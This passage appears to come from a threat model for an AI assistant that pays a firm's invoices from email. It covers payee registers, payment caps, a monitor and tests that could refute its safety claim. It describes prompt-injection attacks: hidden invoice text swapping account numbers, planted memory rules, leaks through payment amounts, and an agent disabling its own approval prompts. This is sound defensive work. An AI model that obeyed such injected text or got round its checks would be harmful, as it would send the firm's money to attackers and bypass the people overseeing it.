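| Coded payment | The monitor writes the payment reference and allows ten payments a day | Quoting the supplier's invoice number on the transfer; clearing a backlog of small bills |
| Image link | The summary appears as plain text, with no images or links | Opening an invoice from the summary |
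| New bank details | The bookkeeper phones the supplier on a number already on file | Changing an account when the supplier can't be reached |
| Missing entry | The weekly review uses the bank statement and the monitor's log, not the summary | None, but the review takes longer |
| Flood | Limits on model calls per mail and per day; an alert when a limit blocks a payment | Reading very long attachments |

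A fence that withdrew the payment tool after the first mail would block more attacks, but it would also block every honest invoice.

#### Why the payee list doesn't come from the request

The rule on payees gives the most protection. *A2AS* (2025) describes the fraud this rule is meant to stop, in which hidden text in a real-looking invoice makes an assistant replace the supplier's account number with the attacker's. Here the planner never handles account numbers, so hidden text cannot make it replace one.

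A rule derived from the user's request would be weaker. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with a model writing Progent's rules for each request. Sixteen of 288 attacks still succeeded, all of them on requests that did not name the recipient's account, such as "pay the bill, like last month". The user's request here, "Pay invoices as they fall due", does not name a recipient either.

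Their own gate applied a standing rule that money could go only to people the user had named or paid before. No attack sent money to the attacker's account, compared with 134 of 288 without a defence. The rule also blocked a legitimate bill whose account number appeared only in the bill. The firm's assistant can pay such a bill if the supplier is already on the register. A register that the bookkeeper edits seems safer than the payment history, because a thief who had once been paid one euro would appear in the history.

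The rule doesn't stop every payment an attacker causes. In 8 of the 288 cases, the agent sent the money to a known payee instead. With a second model, this happened in 11 of 140 cases and moved $41,250, including $40,000 sent in four instalments of $10,000. The daily limit is therefore needed as well as the limit on each payment.

#### Where the other controls are weak

The check on invoice numbers mainly catches accidental duplicates. Mellafe Zuvic's gate prevents repeated payments by using a key from a source the model cannot influence. The firm has no such source, because suppliers choose their own invoice numbers. An attacker who wants a bill paid twice can get the planner to add a letter to the number, so that the check treats the bill as new.

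False amounts are also hard to catch. In an example from *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a planted "Correction" to the cost of a team dinner makes an agent transfer the wrong share to the right colleague. The firm's monitor would allow the same trick with an invoice if the false amount were within its limits.

The restriction on notes addresses a two-stage attack described in *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026). A user asks an agent a question about a document, and the agent saves a rule hidden in it. When the user later asks for a calendar event, the agent adds the attacker's account as an attendee. Such rules can look like ordinary office business. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, a sample mail from a supposed client services team asks that all client mail be copied to an outside address "for proper record-keeping". The assistant's notes have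 no field for such a rule, though an attacker could still plant a false value for the usual amount.

Private data can also leave in a payment. If the planner could write the payment reference, one transfer to a dishonest payee could carry a password. Even if it can't, the amount can take 50,000 values from one cent to €500, which is enough to convey a four-digit PIN. The limit of ten payments a day slows this leak but doesn't stop it.

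Changing a supplier's bank details is probably the most dangerous attack path because it bypasses the monitor. If the bookkeeper updates the account on the assistant's advice, later payments to the thief will pass the monitor. The assistant is a poor judge of such requests. In one test case in *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), the attacker plants a note saying that mismatched account numbers are left over from a bank migration, so that an agent checking invoices for fraud will ignore them. The phone call ensures that the decision doesn't rely on any text the attacker wrote.

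### Trust assumptions

| Assumption | Observation that would show it false |
|---|---|
| Every payment from the account goes through the monitor, and nothing else holds the credential | The bank statement shows a payment that is not in the monitor's log |
| The assistant cannot change the register, the limits, the log or the monitor's clock | A test write from the assistant's machine succeeds, or the register changes without an entry by the bookkeeper |
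| The monitor counts correctly | The statement shows more than €1,500 leaving within 24 hours |
| Each registered account belongs to the supplier it names | A supplier asks for money that the statement shows as paid |
| The bookkeeper reviews every payment each week and stops the assistant if something is wrong | Eight days pass without a signed review, or a planted test payment goes unnoticed |
| The summary viewer loads nothing from outside | A test image link in a summary produces a request at the firm's web server |
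| The model's provider keeps the mail confidential | Someone writes to an address that appears only in a decoy mail the assistant has read |

The assumption about the register and the limits needs the most care, since agents often have write access to more than their designers remember. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* analyses a flaw in GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773) in which a comment in a source file made the agent turn off its own approval prompts and then run a command. The agent could turn them off because it could edit its settings file without asking. The firm therefore runs its monitor on a machine where the assistant can only submit payment requests.

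An assumption can fail without any visible sign, so a decoy address that receives no mail is only weak evidence that the provider has leaked nothing. The test write and the test image give quicker answers because the firm can run them whenever it likes.

### What containment adds in numbers

Suppose 20 malicious emails arrive each day, and each has an independent 1% chance of making the planner do what the attacker wants. All 20 fail with probability 0.99²⁰, or 0.818, so at least one succeeds on about 18% of days. Over a week's 140 emails, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁴⁰, or about 75%.

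The payment limits allow no more than 7 × €1,500 = €10,500 to leave the account in a week, however many attacks succeed, whereas a single successful attack could empty the account without them.

| Success rate per mail | At least one success in a day | At least one success in a week | Most that can leave in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 13.1% | €10,500 |
| 1% | 18.2% | 75.5% | €10,500 |
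| 2% | 33.2% | 94.1% | €10,500 |
| 18% | 98.1% | over 99.9% | €10,500 |

The last two rates come from experiments. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 839 people attacked a simulated mail assistant. Guided by techniques from the successful attacks, 500 new ones were then generated, of which 10 worked against GPT-5.2 and 90 against GPT-5.4-mini. Those attacks tried to make the assistant send a mail rather than pay a bill, so they indicate only that 1% is a reasonable order of magnitude.

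If one success were enough to empty the account, the expected loss in the first week would be 0.755 × €60,000, or about €45,300. With the limits, it is at most 0.755 × €10,500, or about €7,900. Using a model against which a tenth as many attacks succeeded would reduce the weekly chance of a success from 75.5% to 13.1%, but over a year of such mail, at least one success would still be almost certain.

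This calculation requires the 20 mails to be independent, which is doubtful. If they all contain the same text, they will tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, the chance of a bad day falls to 1%, but on that day all 20 work. Notes also create dependence, because one successful write to memory can influence later actions without further contact from the attacker, as *MemSentry* (2026) points out. Neither kind of dependence affects the €10,500, which follows from the monitor's arithmetic.

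The cap depends on how the monitor measures a day, so the limit applies to any 24 hours. If it reset at midnight instead, a review period from Monday noon to Monday noon would include parts of eight calendar days, and €12,000 could leave. The cap also depends on someone doing the weekly review. If the bookkeeper is on holiday and nobody takes over, €21,000 can leave in a fortnight.

This money would go to the firm's real suppliers, not to an outside attacker. Most of the suppliers would presumably return it or credit it against the next bill.

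### When the attacker is a registered payee

A dishonest supplier can keep the money. Suppose the firm's printer is on the register and knows the limits. It could hide an injection in an invoice, but it might not need to. If it sent three plausible €500 bills a day and the assistant paid them all, it would collect the full €10,500 in a week.

Checking where the payment details came from would not help. In Sequeira and Iqbal's example of a payment that their defence should allow, the user asks an agent to pay an electricity bill, and both the account and the amount come from the bill. A false bill from the printer would have the same provenance. The bank would not object either, because the request would carry the firm's valid credential. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes a similar problem in Google's agent payment protocol, where an injection before the signing step can produce a validly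 signed order that the user never intended.

The firm knows who the printer is and can demand the money back, and the weekly review should catch 21 unexplained payments of €500. A more careful printer would add €40 to each of ten genuine invoices a week. The bookkeeper might never notice, and the firm would then lose €20,800 in a year. The weekly cap limits the total loss only if the review catches the fraud.

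Two further measures would reduce this risk. The bookkeeper could give each payee its own limit, such as €500 a week for the printer, but payments over the limit in busy weeks would have to be handled by hand. The monitor could also require an order number that staff had entered before the invoice arrived. This would block payment for work that nobody ordered and, if staff entered the price as well, payment of inflated invoices. But the assistant could then not pay for anything without an order, including electricity. The firm decides against both measures for now and accepts the risk.

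### The claim and its non-goals

The firm can now state its claim:

*Whatever text reaches the assistant, and whatever its planner requests, the assistant can pay only registered payees, at most €500 at a time and €1,500 in any 24 hours, so at most €10,500 can leave the account through it between weekly reviews. Apart from what a payment itself reveals, the assistant cannot send information to anyone except the bookkeeper and the model's provider. Both statements depend on the seven trust assumptions.*

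The claim leaves these harms to people who can do something about them:

| Non-goal | Reason | Owner and task |
|---|---|---|
| Padded, repeated or invented bills from registered payees, within the limits | The monitor doesn't know what the firm ordered | The bookkeeper compares payments with orders and reclaims the difference |
| False or missing statements in the summary | No rule can check whether a summary is honest | The bookkeeper acts only on the bank statement, the original mail or a phone call |
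| Late payment after a flood | The monitor stops payments at its limits, whoever caused them | The bookkeeper pays urgent bills by hand |
| Small leaks through the amount or timing of a payment | Real invoices vary in both | The director keeps PINs and passwords out of the mailbox |
| Theft by staff who can use the bank account directly | The assistant plays no part in it | The director requires two signatures at the bank |

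### Tests that could refute the claim

An ordinary prompt injection test may send the monitor no harmful request at all, as in a case that Ma and colleagues trace, where the filter PIGuard removes the injected text from a bill before the agent reads it. The firm should therefore replace the planner with a script that makes the worst requests it can think of, much as Mellafe Zuvic did with a fixed malicious output. The tests use a copy of the system with a dummy bank account:

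1. Request payments to an unregistered payee, for €500.01, for a negative amount and for "NaN".
2. Request four payments of €500 within 24 hours, including two on either side of midnight.
3. When €500 of the day's limit remains, send two requests for €500 at the same instant. A monitor that checks both before recording either will pay twice.
4. Restart the monitor after it has paid €1,500, then request another payment. A total kept only in the program's memory would return to zero.
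5. From the assistant's machine, try to edit the register, change the monitor's clock and contact the bank directly.
6. Have the script write an image link into the summary, and check whether the viewer requests the image.

In the first four tests, a single payment beyond the limits refutes the claim, and the firm has to repair the monitor before relying on it again. If an attack succeeds in either of the last two tests, an assumption is false and the claim no longer applies. The firm should also record how many forbidden requests reached the monitor.

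The weekly review needs its own test. The director can add a €480 payment with no matching order to the records and see whether the bookkeeper asks about it. If the bookkeeper misses it, nobody can count on a fraud ending within a week, even though the monitor may be sound.

An injection that makes the assistant pay the printer twice would not refute the claim, because the claim allows it. Such results are still worth recording, because they show how often the bookkeeper will need to reclaim money.

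### Changes that require a new threat model

Adding a browser would change the threat model the most. Anyone who can publish a web page could then put text in the planner's input. The assistant could also send mailbox text to outsiders by including it in the address of a page it requests, so the claim that it cannot send them information would no longer be true. The payment limits would still hold because the monitor does not depend on what the planner reads.

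A tool for sending mail would have the same effect on confidentiality. It would also let an attacker write to the firm's clients in the firm's name, a harm the current list of assets doesn't cover. Letting the assistant register payees would remove the restriction on who can receive money, but the daily limit would remain.

Some small changes still need a review. If the firm starts paying foreign suppliers, the monitor must convert currencies before it compares an amount with €500. Adding a second assistant with its own monitor on the same account would double the weekly cap to €21,000, and so would reviewing payments every two weeks. Allowing free-text notes would again let attackers plant rules.

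The payment limits would still apply if the firm switched to another model, because they don't depend on which model plans the agent's actions. But the firm would have to check how the new provider handles its mail.
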